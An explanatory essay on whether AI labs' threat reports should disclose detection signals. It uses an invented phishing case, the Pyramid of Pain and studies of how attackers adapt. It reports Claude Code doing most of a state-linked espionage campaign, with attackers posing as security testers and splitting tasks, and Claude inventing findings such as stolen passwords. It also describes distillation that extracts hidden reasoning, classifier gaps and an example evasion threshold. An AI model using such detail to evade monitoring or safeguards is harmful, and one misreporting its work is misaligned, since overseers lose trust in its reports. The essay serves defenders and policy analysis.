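# Publishing or withholding detection methods in AI threat reports

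## What is a detection signal, and what can a report reveal about it?

A threat report is a public account of misuse that a company found on its own service, usually written as case studies of the people it banned. Security firms have published reports on hacking groups for well over a decade, and AI companies now publish their own. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have described groups that used their chatbots to write fraudulent emails, repair malicious software and run fake dating profiles. Other companies use these reports to look for the same people on their own systems. Journalists, researchers and officials can use them to judge how well the company polices its service. People the company has banned or has not yet caught can also read them.

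A detection signal is any observable feature that a defender uses to flag an account, a request or a piece of content. It might be a phrase in a prompt, a payment card shared by many accounts, or a web domain used in an earlier fraud. Once attackers learn of a signal, they may change their behavior so that it catches fewer of them, which is called signal decay. The risk a lab takes by publishing depends on the kind of signal it names and how precisely it describes that signal.

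### How a lab finds misuse

In an invented example, fraudsters want the bank details of university staff. Over nine days, they open 38 accounts with an AI lab and use its chatbot to write emails in the name of a payroll office, asking staff to confirm their details at payroll-check.example. Some of the emails have an attachment containing a small program that copies saved passwords.

Anthropic's first line of detection is a set of automatic classifiers, which are trained models that sort requests or outputs into allowed and suspect. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these classifiers are themselves Claude models, and several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for one type of harm. When one flags something, the system can add instructions that steer the chatbot's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

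The payroll emails score 0.5 on the lab's phishing classifier, where 1 is certain phishing and the lab blocks at 0.9. Real payroll offices write such emails every week, and a request to translate one into Dutch looks like ordinary translation work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in this "gray zone", where translating a text, modifying code or creating a website may be innocent or abusive depending on context. Blocking everything at 0.5 would shut out many honest customers, so the lab lets the emails through and keeps the scores.

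An AI provider also holds data that no single conversation contains, such as when and from which network address each account was opened, how it pays and how much it sends. Anthropic compares signs of abuse, such as a sudden spike in activity, with typical account behaviour. It also summarizes individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to catch conduct that looks harmful only in aggregate, a technique it calls hierarchical summarization. This method can detect harms that nobody listed beforehand. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that its monitoring of computer use flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the written specification did not explicitly cover.

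Links between accounts often reveal more than the text does. The 38 payroll accounts pay with three prepaid cards and start work within the same twenty minutes every morning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes similar links in a real case of illicit distillation, the covert harvesting of a model's outputs in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese lab DeepSeek and described identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across the accounts. It also printed an approximation of a typical prompt from such campaigns, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. That request alone would not get a customer banned, but a pattern emerges when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

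Sometimes the first lead comes from outside the lab. The investigation in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) began with a tip from WhatsApp about a network in Cambodia. In the payroll case, an email provider sends the lab a list of addresses that recently sent phishing mail, and one matches an account's email address.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation in context, including behaviour over time, because automated systems may detect a signal of concern without capturing intent. In the payroll case, the investigator reads the earlier conversations and finds one in which a user asked the chatbot to repair the code of a page at payroll-check.example. The page imitates a bank's login form and sends whatever visitors type to the page's owner, which establishes the intent that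 the scores and the cards had left unclear.

The lab bans all 38 accounts. OpenAI's procedure after a ban includes banning the user's other accounts, acting against new ones and hearing appeals. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company also uses its findings after a ban to improve its classifiers and policies and, when relevant, shares them with governments, partner organisations and the public. Very few bans can lead to a published case study, since Anthropic reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 alone.

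### Traces of the attacker and facts about the detector

The investigator's file on the payroll group contains two quite different kinds of information, and arguments about openness easily run them together.

One kind of signal is a trace of the attacker, such as the domain, the password-stealing program or the addresses that sent the emails. Security specialists call this an indicator of compromise, or IOC. It exists outside the lab, so anyone with suitable logs can search for it. A university that learns of payroll-check.example can block the site that afternoon and check which of its staff have already visited. The attackers learn that somebody has found their domain, but very little about how.

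The other kind is information about the lab's detector, such as the fact that it flagged accounts for three shared cards and a common starting time. A university cannot use this because it cannot see the lab's payment records. Another AI lab could look for the same pattern among its own customers. The payroll group could use it immediately to avoid detection, as could any other group that runs its accounts the same way, including groups the lab has not yet discovered. Publishing an account pattern may therefore keep the lab from detecting many groups, whereas publishing a domain loses it one lead on one group.

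Details about an attacker can also reveal what a lab can detect. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a phishing investigation in which at least one email address behind a ChatGPT account had also reportedly sent phishing messages. The address is a trace of the attacker, but disclosing that link also reveals that OpenAI can match sign-up addresses against outside reports of phishing. A bare list of IOCs can also be revealing. If the payroll group owns twelve domains and the lab publishes ten, the group learns which two the lab either missed or withheld.

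### Five levels of detail

A lab can disclose more or less exact information about a case. The scale below has five levels of exactness, each with an example from the payroll case.

| Level | What the lab publishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | That monitoring exists and which harms it covers | "We use automated systems and human review to find phishing." |
| 2 | The actor's behaviour | "The group posed as university payroll offices, translated its emails into Dutch and asked for help with a fake login page." |
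| 3 | The actor's infrastructure, as IOCs | The domain payroll-check.example and the digital fingerprint of the password-stealing program |
| 4 | Signals computed from the lab's own data | "The 38 accounts paid with three prepaid cards and started work within the same twenty minutes each morning." |
| 5 | Rules, thresholds and code | "Flag any five accounts on one card that start within twenty minutes of each other and average more than 0.4 on the phishing classifier." |

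OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page is a real example of level 1. It lists methods, most of which a fraudster would have assumed anyway: classifiers, blocklists, user reports, human review and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known bad files.

Level 2 covers what security specialists call tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), an actor's ways of working. OpenAI's phishing case is mostly at this level. It describes polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, and requests to debug malicious code, but OpenAI shared the indicators themselves with industry partners. At level 3, a case on fraudulent dating apps in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists domains, a network address and the names of app packages. Anthropic listed only infrastructure it judged to be under the operators' control,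 and gave indicators specific to the app stores directly to Apple and Google.

Level 4 is the first level that describes the detector rather than the attacker. Anthropic's remarks on shared payment methods and coordinated timing belong to level 4, though they are vaguer than the invented example because they name the signals without giving quantities. A group that knows only that shared cards look suspicious has to guess how many accounts can safely share a card, and may buy 38 cards, one for each account, to be sure. If it knows the level 5 rule, it can work out that four accounts per card is safe and that it needs only ten cards.

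The scale measures how much a report reveals, which is only a rough guide to how much harm the disclosure does. A level 2 description can reveal the detector if it focuses on the unusual habit that exposed the group. Knowing a level 4 signal, however, may be of little use to attackers who cannot avoid producing it.

### What it costs an attacker to change

*The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), by the security specialist David Bianco, ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders make them unusable. Bianco wrote the post after the security firm Mandiant published a long report on a hacking group it called APT1, with seven appendices of technical detail. Readers focused on the list of domain names. As far as Bianco could see, few discussed the appendix on how the group's forty-odd tools behaved, though the group would have found the tools much harder to replace than the domain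 names.

Hash values, at the bottom of the pyramid, are fingerprints that a mathematical function computes from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file produces an entirely different fingerprint, so the payroll group can defeat a published hash by adding one empty byte to its program. Network addresses come next, and an attacker who uses an anonymising service may change them without noticing. Domain names are slightly harder to change, because somebody has to register, pay for and host them, and a new one may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

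Artifacts are in the middle. They are the distinctive marks that an attacker's activity leaves on a network or a machine, such as a misplaced space in the text a program uses to identify itself to websites. Before removing one, the attacker must work out what gave the program away. Tools are above artifacts, and an attacker who loses one must find or write another and learn to use it. TTPs are at the top, and an attacker who loses those has to learn new ways of working or, as Bianco hoped, give up.

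Higher indicators, which are more painful for attackers to change, are less fragile, meaning that they stay useful for longer, but they are also less precise, according to Paine and colleagues (2023) in *Indicators of Compromise*. The paper is RFC 9424, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. A good hash almost never matches the wrong file, but harmless software may identify itself in the same way as a malicious program, and a broad pattern of behaviour will catch innocent people even more often. Defenders can recover some precision by requiring two weak indicators together, as the payroll rule does with cards and starting times. Paine and colleagues add that the exact trade-off between pain, fragility and precision still needs research.

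Indicators near the top of the pyramid are also harder to obtain. According to counts by Paine and colleagues, AlienVault, an open exchange for threat data, had about 5.5 million file hashes in January 2023, compared with some 27,000 families of malicious software and 631 groups with a known combination of TTPs. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* suggests also reading the pyramid as a ranking of how difficult detection is for the defender. The amount of work that detection creates for an attacker can also change. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malicious software whenever a security product detected it, which makes detection at the lower and middle levels much less disruptive to the attacker.

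Bianco designed the pyramid for break-ins to computer networks, and it does not include an AI lab's account data. The payroll signals would sit at different heights on it. A common starting time is near the bottom, since a few lines of code can randomise it. Shared cards are somewhat higher, because each extra card takes money and effort to get. Near the top is the group's need for large numbers of emails asking strangers for bank details. It can reword the emails, but it cannot run this fraud without them. All three are facts about the lab's detector at level 4, but the consequences of publishing them would be very different.

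### From discovery to end of life

Indicators also age, and RFC 9424 divides the life of an IOC into seven stages: discovery, assessment, sharing, deployment, detection, reaction and end of life. In the case of payroll-check.example, the investigator discovers the domain in the conversation about the login page. The lab then assesses how fresh the domain is and whether the group owns it or has broken into somebody else's website.

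Sharing works best with context, such as the domain's role in the fraud and the date it was last used. The sender can attach a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common scheme for stating how widely the recipient may share the information, from anyone to nobody outside the original exchange. Universities then add the domain to their mail filters and firewalls. When an employee clicks a link to the domain, the filter detects the match and may log it, send an alert or block the connection. An investigation may then find a second domain, which starts the cycle again.

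An indicator expires when the attackers stop using it, the hosting company closes the site or the indicator passes a preset age. Many last only days. Defenders should delete expired indicators, because a network address that a fraudster used last month may belong to a legitimate business today. Paine and colleagues still see value in short-lived indicators. Attackers do not always bother to change them, and a defender who knows of one but fails to block it misses a chance to stop the attack.

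This life cycle fits traces of the attacker, which everyone expects to expire. Publishing an indicator may make it expire sooner, but it also lets many more people use it while it still works. The lab's account pattern has no natural expiry. It could keep catching groups that don't exist yet, as long as they keep sharing cards.

### The dilemma

The lab must now decide what to publish about the payroll case. If it publishes the domain and the card pattern, universities can block the site, other labs can search for similar accounts, and outsiders can judge whether the 38 bans were justified. But the fraudsters can also read the report, register a new domain and buy more cards. If the lab publishes neither, the pattern may keep working as a detection signal, but universities have nothing to search for and the public must take the lab's word that it banned the right people.

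## What do AI labs publish about detection, and what do they keep back?

OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024 and Anthropic since March 2025, so both have had to decide many times, like the payroll lab, whether to publish or withhold detection methods. Google also publishes on the subject, including a 2026 tracker on illicit distillation. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic describe at length what banned users did and sometimes print traces of that activity, but they contain much less about the signals that exposed those users.

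### What OpenAI's case studies contain

OpenAI says it shares its findings so that the industry and wider society can better identify and avoid threats. That mainly requires publishing level 2, the actor's behaviour. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) cover who the users were, how they behaved, what they asked the model to produce and what effect it had. In one case, romance scammers, probably operating from Cambodia, bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf and yachts. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist sent the men to Telegram, where the scammers demanded larger and larger payments for "missions". Readers of the case could recognise the fraud, but OpenAI does not explain how it found the accounts.

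In cases like this, the most useful trace is often the name of a front. OpenAI names Nimbus Hub Consulting, a supposed Hong Kong firm that invited American officials and analysts to paid consultations, and "Dr Manuel Godsin", a commentator on African politics who, as far as OpenAI could find, left no credible evidence of existing. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) names the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) summarises the most recent case, which involves a fake research organisation called the Social Research Center. A front needs a reputation to be useful, so its owners lose more when a lab names it than when a lab names a web domain.

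For hacking cases, OpenAI sometimes points to indicators that others have already published. It linked the phishing accounts in its October 2025 report to a group that the security firm Volexity tracks as UTA0388. Volexity's report on the group contains indicators of compromise, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out, so defenders can get a list there without the hackers learning which entries OpenAI had seen. In OpenAI's case on Korean-language malware from the same month, the indicators overlapped with a report by another security firm, Trellix.

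OpenAI publishes signals from its own data (level 4) mostly as evidence of where users came from. The people behind Nimbus Hub were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, connected through VPNs and wrote in simplified characters, although Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones. These details make the attribution more credible, but they also show the next group what to change if it wants to pass as a Hong Kong firm.

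The table places six publications on the scale from level 1 (that monitoring exists) to level 5 (the detection rule itself). Three of them are discussed in more detail below: Anthropic's reports of November 2025 and September 2026, and a June 2026 study by its staff.

| Lab and publication | Highest level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 4, in passing | An address used to open a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages |
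| OpenAI, February 2026 | 4, as evidence of origin | Accounts "mostly active during mainland Chinese business hours" |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 4, in general terms | "sustained request rates of multiple operations per second" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 4 | "shared payment methods, and coordinated timing" |
| Anthropic staff, June 2026 | 2, as statistics | 54 of 832 banned accounts used AI to move through a victim's network |
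| Anthropic, September 2026 | 4, in a few cases | Logins through "proxies shared with a banned account farm" |

None of the six reports gives a threshold or a rule, which would be level 5. A high level does not mean that a report is useful to defenders. Anthropic's November 2025 report reached level 4 but included no level 3 indicators, and security specialists criticized it for leaving them out.

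### The dispute over GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Over ten days it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

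The claim that drew most attention was Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code, its programming agent, carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The group built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Its operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic added that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

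Anthropic's only explanation of how it caught the group was that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. It gave a little more detail as evidence that a machine was doing the work: thousands of requests at peak, several operations per second, and far more data going into the model than text coming out. An attacker can infer that speed and persistence attract attention. But slowing down would give up much of the advantage of automation, so the disclosure probably did little to weaken Anthropic's detection.

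The report contained no domains, network addresses or file hashes, which are what network defenders usually look for first. It described the group's open-source tools only by type, such as network scanners and password crackers. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher based in the UK, complained about the missing indicators, writing that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report," according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He also said that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

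The Stack collected similar complaints. An offensive security specialist who writes as djnn listed what a threat report normally contains: domains, file hashes, the addresses and dates of phishing emails, the tools the attackers used, recommendations, and a mapping to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. djnn found none of these in Anthropic's report and complained that little in it was verifiable. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Without evidence that outsiders could check, Anthropic could do little to answer suspicions about its motives.

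Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he said. The article gives no reason for that decision. Klein also gave some evidence, absent from the report, linking the group to China. Its infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and it mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

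Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for different details: which tasks AI had really accelerated, how the agents worked together, where the model had made things up and how often people had to step in. Easterly argued that sharing prompts, code samples and failures would help defenders learn and anticipate what comes next.

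Publishing IOCs would have answered only part of this criticism. Companies that Anthropic had not contacted could have searched their own logs for the group's addresses, and independent analysts could have tested the link to earlier Chinese operations. But the estimate of 80 to 90 percent rests on Anthropic's records of how the group used Claude, so IOCs could not have confirmed it. Easterly's questions bear more directly on that estimate, but full answers to them might have given other attackers working examples of prompts that got past Claude's safeguards. Anthropic did not make that argument in the report or, as far as CyberScoop reported, in Klein's interview.

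### A catalogue of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic later supplied part of what djnn had missed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic had banned the accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and the researchers chose accounts they knew enough about to identify techniques. They wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the techniques and looked them up in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics, which are the broad aims of an attack, such as gaining access or stealing data.

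The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together components for the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such components, which would give a score of zero to a user who had built working malware but had no known victim. The researchers wanted such cases to stand out.

Most accounts used AI to prepare attacks. About 69 percent sought help developing tools, mainly malware, and about 65 percent sought help disguising files or code. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, used AI for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network). Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

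Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, and attackers who stayed hidden may work quite differently.

Anthropic says it is extending its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, and developing signals for attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps by itself or controls outside tools. Attackers can infer from this and the published rankings that lateral movement and the theft of stored passwords will attract more attention, but the most they can do in response is carry out those steps without Claude.

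The study also returns to GTG-1002. The group received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts had used at least as many techniques as its 30. It ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected open-source hacking tools to it. Guru and colleagues say the group differed from the others in how it chained ordinary techniques together. The study's description answers some of Easterly's questions about how the agents operated, but it contains no prompts or code. Anthropic anonymised the account data and says it continues to share technical indicators with partners in government and industry.

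### Indicators in the September 2026 report

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes many of the details that critics said were missing a year earlier. Of its 43 case studies, 17 include a list of indicators. SenseTime and MiniMax, two Chinese AI companies that share a section, are counted as one case.

| Type of misuse | Cases | Cases with indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | 5 |
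| Influence operations | 9 | 6 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 5 |
| Dating-app fraud | 1 | 1 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 0 |
| Biology | 5 | 0 |
| Illicit distillation | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 17 |

The change is clearest in the hacking cases. In a case on suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, Anthropic lists the attackers' network addresses, their Telegram groups and the places where they stored stolen files. The only hacking case without such a list is about a Chinese-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to search for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic does not explain the exception or say whether the earlier criticism led it to publish such lists in the other cases.

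The report uses "indicators" for very different things. In two cases on Chinese surveillance, the lists include features of the users' documents. One list has internal templates and the vocabulary of state security, and the other has output formats. A university cannot search its network logs for these features, but another AI lab could look for them in its users' prompts. They are closer to detection signals than a domain is, and publishing them carries more of the level 4 risk.

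A case about fabricated news in Bangladesh has the same problem. The operator's program asked Claude for fixed batches of 15 headlines, 3 detailed stories and 15 image prompts, and Anthropic lists this output format among the indicators. Anthropic also says it has built detections around the operation's "behavioral signatures", but does not disclose whether the batch sizes are among them. If they are, the operator can evade that check by changing three numbers in the program.

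Anthropic chose more carefully what to publish in its case on a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. It printed a sample of the sites and a technical identifier that ties the whole network to a single hosting account. The complete list is available separately. Because Anthropic gives the total and calls its list a sample, the agency cannot infer that Anthropic overlooked the missing sites. Other companies can use the identifier to find sites outside the sample, at least until the agency moves them to new accounts.

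The dating-app case divides its information by who can use it. A Chinese studio had built more than 20 apps in which about three quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person, and at least 25,000 people talked to those profiles within two weeks. The published list covers only the studio's own infrastructure, so a network administrator can block its domains without cutting off an unrelated business.

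The report also describes in general terms how the studio deceived the app stores. One component became active only while Apple or Google was reviewing an app, and the studio varied names in the code so that its apps would not look alike. The precise details went to Apple and Google, which review the apps. Ordinary readers lose little without them, because they still learn how the deception worked.

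The three areas without any indicators are harder to explain. Engineers who use Claude to write guidance software for a rocket may leave few traces that an outside network could block. But illicit distillation runs through thousands of fraudulent accounts and shared proxy services that other AI labs could look for. In February 2026, Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators on distillation with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. That may be enough for those recipients, but journalists and independent researchers cannot check the accusations made against named companies.

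### Distillation reports became less specific about detection

Anthropic's two reports on illicit distillation, from February and September 2026, differ in how much they reveal about the evidence. In February, Anthropic attributed campaigns to three Chinese labs and gave some grounds for each. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, the data sent with a request other than its text. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. It also named the general signs of distillation: huge volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content most valuable for training a model.

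By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger campaigns with more detailed numbers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. It also explained the attackers' methods more fully than before. Claude's interface returns a coded reference in place of the model's raw reasoning. Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

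The section on detection is much less detailed. Anthropic says it uses "metadata", looks for "signals of irregular activity" and has classifiers for attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It attributes the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence, but does not explain how it linked most of them. The case studies do include a few details. One group of nearly 5,000 accounts serving Alibaba used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that route traffic through home internet connections. Fraudsters would expect a lab to look for all three, so naming them reveals less than February's remark about coordinated timing.

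Anthropic is more open about defences that customers would notice anyway. It says that Claude now summarises its reasoning, that new API accounts can no longer change the text that precedes that reasoning in a longer conversation, and that some suspicious users must verify their identity. Developers need to know about these restrictions because they may affect their software.

OpenAI's account of a similar campaign met the same objection as the GTG-1002 report. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators extracted protected reasoning by manipulating the model's interactions, not by breaking OpenAI's encryption. OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were behind part of the campaign, but it offered no hard evidence for this, according to *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026). An accusation against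 a named competitor needs stronger public evidence than the ban of an anonymous scammer, and much of that evidence is likely to be account data that is also used for detection.

The labs say more about how a case began when the lead came from outside, which they can do without revealing anything about their own detectors. OpenAI credits Meta with the tip that led to "Dr Godsin". Anthropic credits OpenAI in a case on fake grassroots posts in Kenya, and it credits the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner in a case on Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. When Anthropic found the users itself, it usually mentions only "internal investigations" or "internal detections".

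### What the biology classifier lets through

The September report makes one unusually frank disclosure about what a detector lets through. In two cases, scientists in state-supported programmes used Claude for work on toxins. One built a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones, with the stated aim of developing painkillers, and the other redesigned several toxins by computer. Anthropic's biological safety classifier let most of this work through, which Anthropic says was "by design". The classifier is meant to stop novices from getting information that would help them make known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. These users were experts working on new compounds, which could become either medicines or poisons.

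Skilled users can learn from the admission that work on new toxins may fall outside the classifier's scope. They could already see much of this because Claude kept answering them. Policymakers and the public could not find out that way, and the disclosure corrects any impression that the classifier blocks all dangerous biology. It also supports Anthropic's case that labs should offer advanced biological capabilities only to users they have vetted. The company argues that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in this field.

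Other passages reveal weak points less directly. A researcher who planned to adapt bird flu to mammals worked entirely with two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers blocked such requests on stronger ones. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up on harvesting cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. In a case involving Iranian malware, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but did worse when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. These details help outsiders judge the safeguards, but attackers can also use them to decide where to try first.

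### The reasons labs give for withholding

Anthropic explains most fully why it withholds details in the biology cases. It leaves out the names of institutions and countries, along with specific biological agents and techniques, although the case studies name chikungunya and avian influenza. Anthropic writes that the people involved are working scientists and that identifying them or their laboratories could put them in danger. It does not claim that they intended harm. OpenAI likewise blurs comments by unrelated social media users in its screenshots. Both measures serve to protect people rather than to keep a detector effective.

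Anthropic states a criterion for the dating-app list but mostly gives no reasons elsewhere. It does not explain why the weapons and distillation cases lack indicators, or why it shows only what it calls a small sample of the distillers' techniques. Klein expressed a preference in the remark about GTG-1002 but did not defend it. The obvious explanation is that attackers read the reports and adapt, but Anthropic does not offer it in any of these cases.

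## Do attackers change their behaviour once a signal is public?

Labs rarely explain why they withhold a detection signal, but the usual worry is that attackers will read about it and change what they do. Some do, occasionally within a day. Others carry on much as before, and many have already abandoned a domain or network address by the time anyone publishes it. A lab that publishes a signal loses the time the signal would otherwise have kept working. Researchers have measured that time for some kinds of signal but can only guess at it for others.

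### A year of government network records

*Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, Delft University of Technology, 2025) reports the largest measurement. It tests American officials' claim that publishing IOCs "imposes costs" on attackers by forcing them to replace whatever defenders have found. US Cyber Command has released intelligence on foreign hackers since 2018 partly for this reason. If the claim is right, attackers should abandon a domain or address soon after its publication, and traffic to it should fall.

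The team took IOCs from the feeds of two leading threat intelligence firms, both unnamed. A partner organisation held 356 days of records from several government networks, ending in September 2024. The records included details such as addresses and domains, but not the content of the traffic. The researchers counted each appearance of an IOC in the records as a sighting. Because the partner had stored the records, it could search traffic from both before and after an IOC was published. Earlier studies had concentrated on the period after publication.

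To reduce false alarms, the researchers kept only IOCs that the firms had labelled malicious with high confidence and removed addresses belonging to harmless internet scanners. Their main analysis covers the 50 days before and after publication, and they got much the same results with 10, 100 and 150 days. The two feeds contained about 236 million entries over the year, more than 98 percent of which never appeared in the records. In the main analysis, 248,261 entries appeared.

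Attackers had apparently stopped using 81 percent of these indicators of compromise (IOCs) before the firms published them. The other 19 percent were seen after publication, and 1.2 percent of all the IOCs were seen only then. The median IOC was last seen 27 days before publication. Most of that gap came from the firm that supplied nearly all the sighted IOCs. The other firm's feed consisted mainly of file hashes, which rarely show up in network records because encryption hides files in transit. Only 893 of its IOCs were seen, and their median last sighting came two days before publication.

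Bouwman and colleagues then estimated how much an IOC's activity fell after publication, using a regression that compares each IOC with itself over time. In simplified form:

sighting = usual level for this IOC + usual level for this date + β × after publication + error

"Sighting" is 1 if the IOC appeared on a given day and 0 otherwise. The first two terms on the right control for lasting differences between IOCs and for changes that affected all of them on the same date. "After publication" is 0 until the firm releases the IOC and 1 afterwards. The estimate for β was −0.032, meaning that an IOC's chance of appearing on a given day was 3.2 percentage points lower after publication. Without the first two terms, the estimated fall was 16.1 points, so differences between IOCs and between dates account for most of the raw fall.

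The fuller model explains about 8 percent of the variation in when a given IOC appeared (8.1 percent in the paper's results, 8.2 in its conclusions). The researchers call this small but meaningful, and infer that unmeasured factors also matter. Traffic was already declining well before publication, so that earlier trend may account for some of the 3.2 points. The researchers make no causal claim. To support one, a firm would have to publish some IOCs at random and withhold others, which would leave its customers exposed to attacks it knew about.

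About 99 percent of the sighted IOCs were network addresses, which are among the easiest things for an attacker to replace. Domains lasted somewhat longer. In a group of 92 newly registered domains, the median last sighting came 28 days after publication. The researchers warn that this group is too small to generalise from, but it is the closest match in the study to payroll-check.example. A university that blocked one of these domains on the day of publication would typically have been protected from it for about four weeks.

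### What "publication" meant

The study counts an IOC as published when it first entered one of the two feeds, which go only to paying customers. Attackers could learn about it then by watching the feeds, but nobody knows how many do. A new entry in a feed of millions attracts far less attention than a report that journalists write about. Bouwman and colleagues accept that attackers might respond differently to a public release. They had hoped to study IOCs that governments had published, but there were too few for statistical analysis.

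Some of the IOCs may already have been public before the firm behind nearly all the sightings listed them. The firm told its customers when an open blocklist had listed an IOC first, and those listings came about 30 days earlier, around the time activity peaked. The researchers suggest that the firm may have spent the month checking the IOCs. But some attackers may have dropped an address because of the earlier listing, so the 81 percent may include reactions to publications that the study did not count.

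Defenders could also have caused the fall in sightings after publication. The partner organisation used the two firms' products, so it may have blocked addresses or cleaned infected computers when a new IOC arrived. Sightings would then fall even if the attackers noticed nothing and kept using the same address against other targets.

For an AI lab, the results apply to traces of the attacker (level 3 on the scale of detail). If a lab took several weeks to investigate a phishing campaign, the attackers have probably stopped using many of the addresses it found. The lab therefore loses little by publishing them, but other defenders will block few attacks with them. Those defenders gain more by searching old records for past break-ins, and Bouwman and colleagues advise them to keep such records for at least 30 days. The figures do not apply to signals computed from a lab's own data (level 4),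 because those do not expire when one attacker moves on.

### Hacking groups after a public report

Dennesen and Siedlarz, then at the security firm FireEye, took the opposite approach by following individual hacking groups after reports about them appeared. They described this work in *Hide and Seek*, a talk at the 2016 RSA Conference for security specialists. In the groups' names, APT ("advanced persistent threat") marks groups that work for a state, and FIN marks groups that steal for profit.

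| Group | Publication | What FireEye saw next |
|---|---|---|
| FIN4 | Report on the group, December 2014 | It appeared to shut down that month |
| APT3 | Blog post on an attack, June 2015 | New emails, file names and malware one day later |
| APT12 | White paper on its RIPTIDE malware, June 2014 | A rapid move to new malware with stronger encryption |
| APT17 | Report on how its malware received instructions, May 2015 | The same method with different marker text by August |
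| APT28 | More than 20 reports, October 2014 to October 2015 | Continued attacks, with new methods and tools |

FIN4 targeted more than 100 organisations for information that would help it trade shares. It was adding dozens of new targets in the week before the report, so it does not seem to have been winding down already. APT28 collected intelligence for the Russian state. It certainly knew about the reports, because within a day of one blog post in July 2015 it redirected a domain used in the attack to the network of Trend Micro, a security firm. It then put more resources into its attacks, developing new malware and using several software flaws that were not publicly known.

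Dennesen and Siedlarz attribute the difference to incentives. A criminal group can stop when its work becomes too risky, or look for easier victims, but a group ordered to spy on particular governments has to find another way in. They also expect exposure to hurt most the groups that have few tools and adapt poorly.

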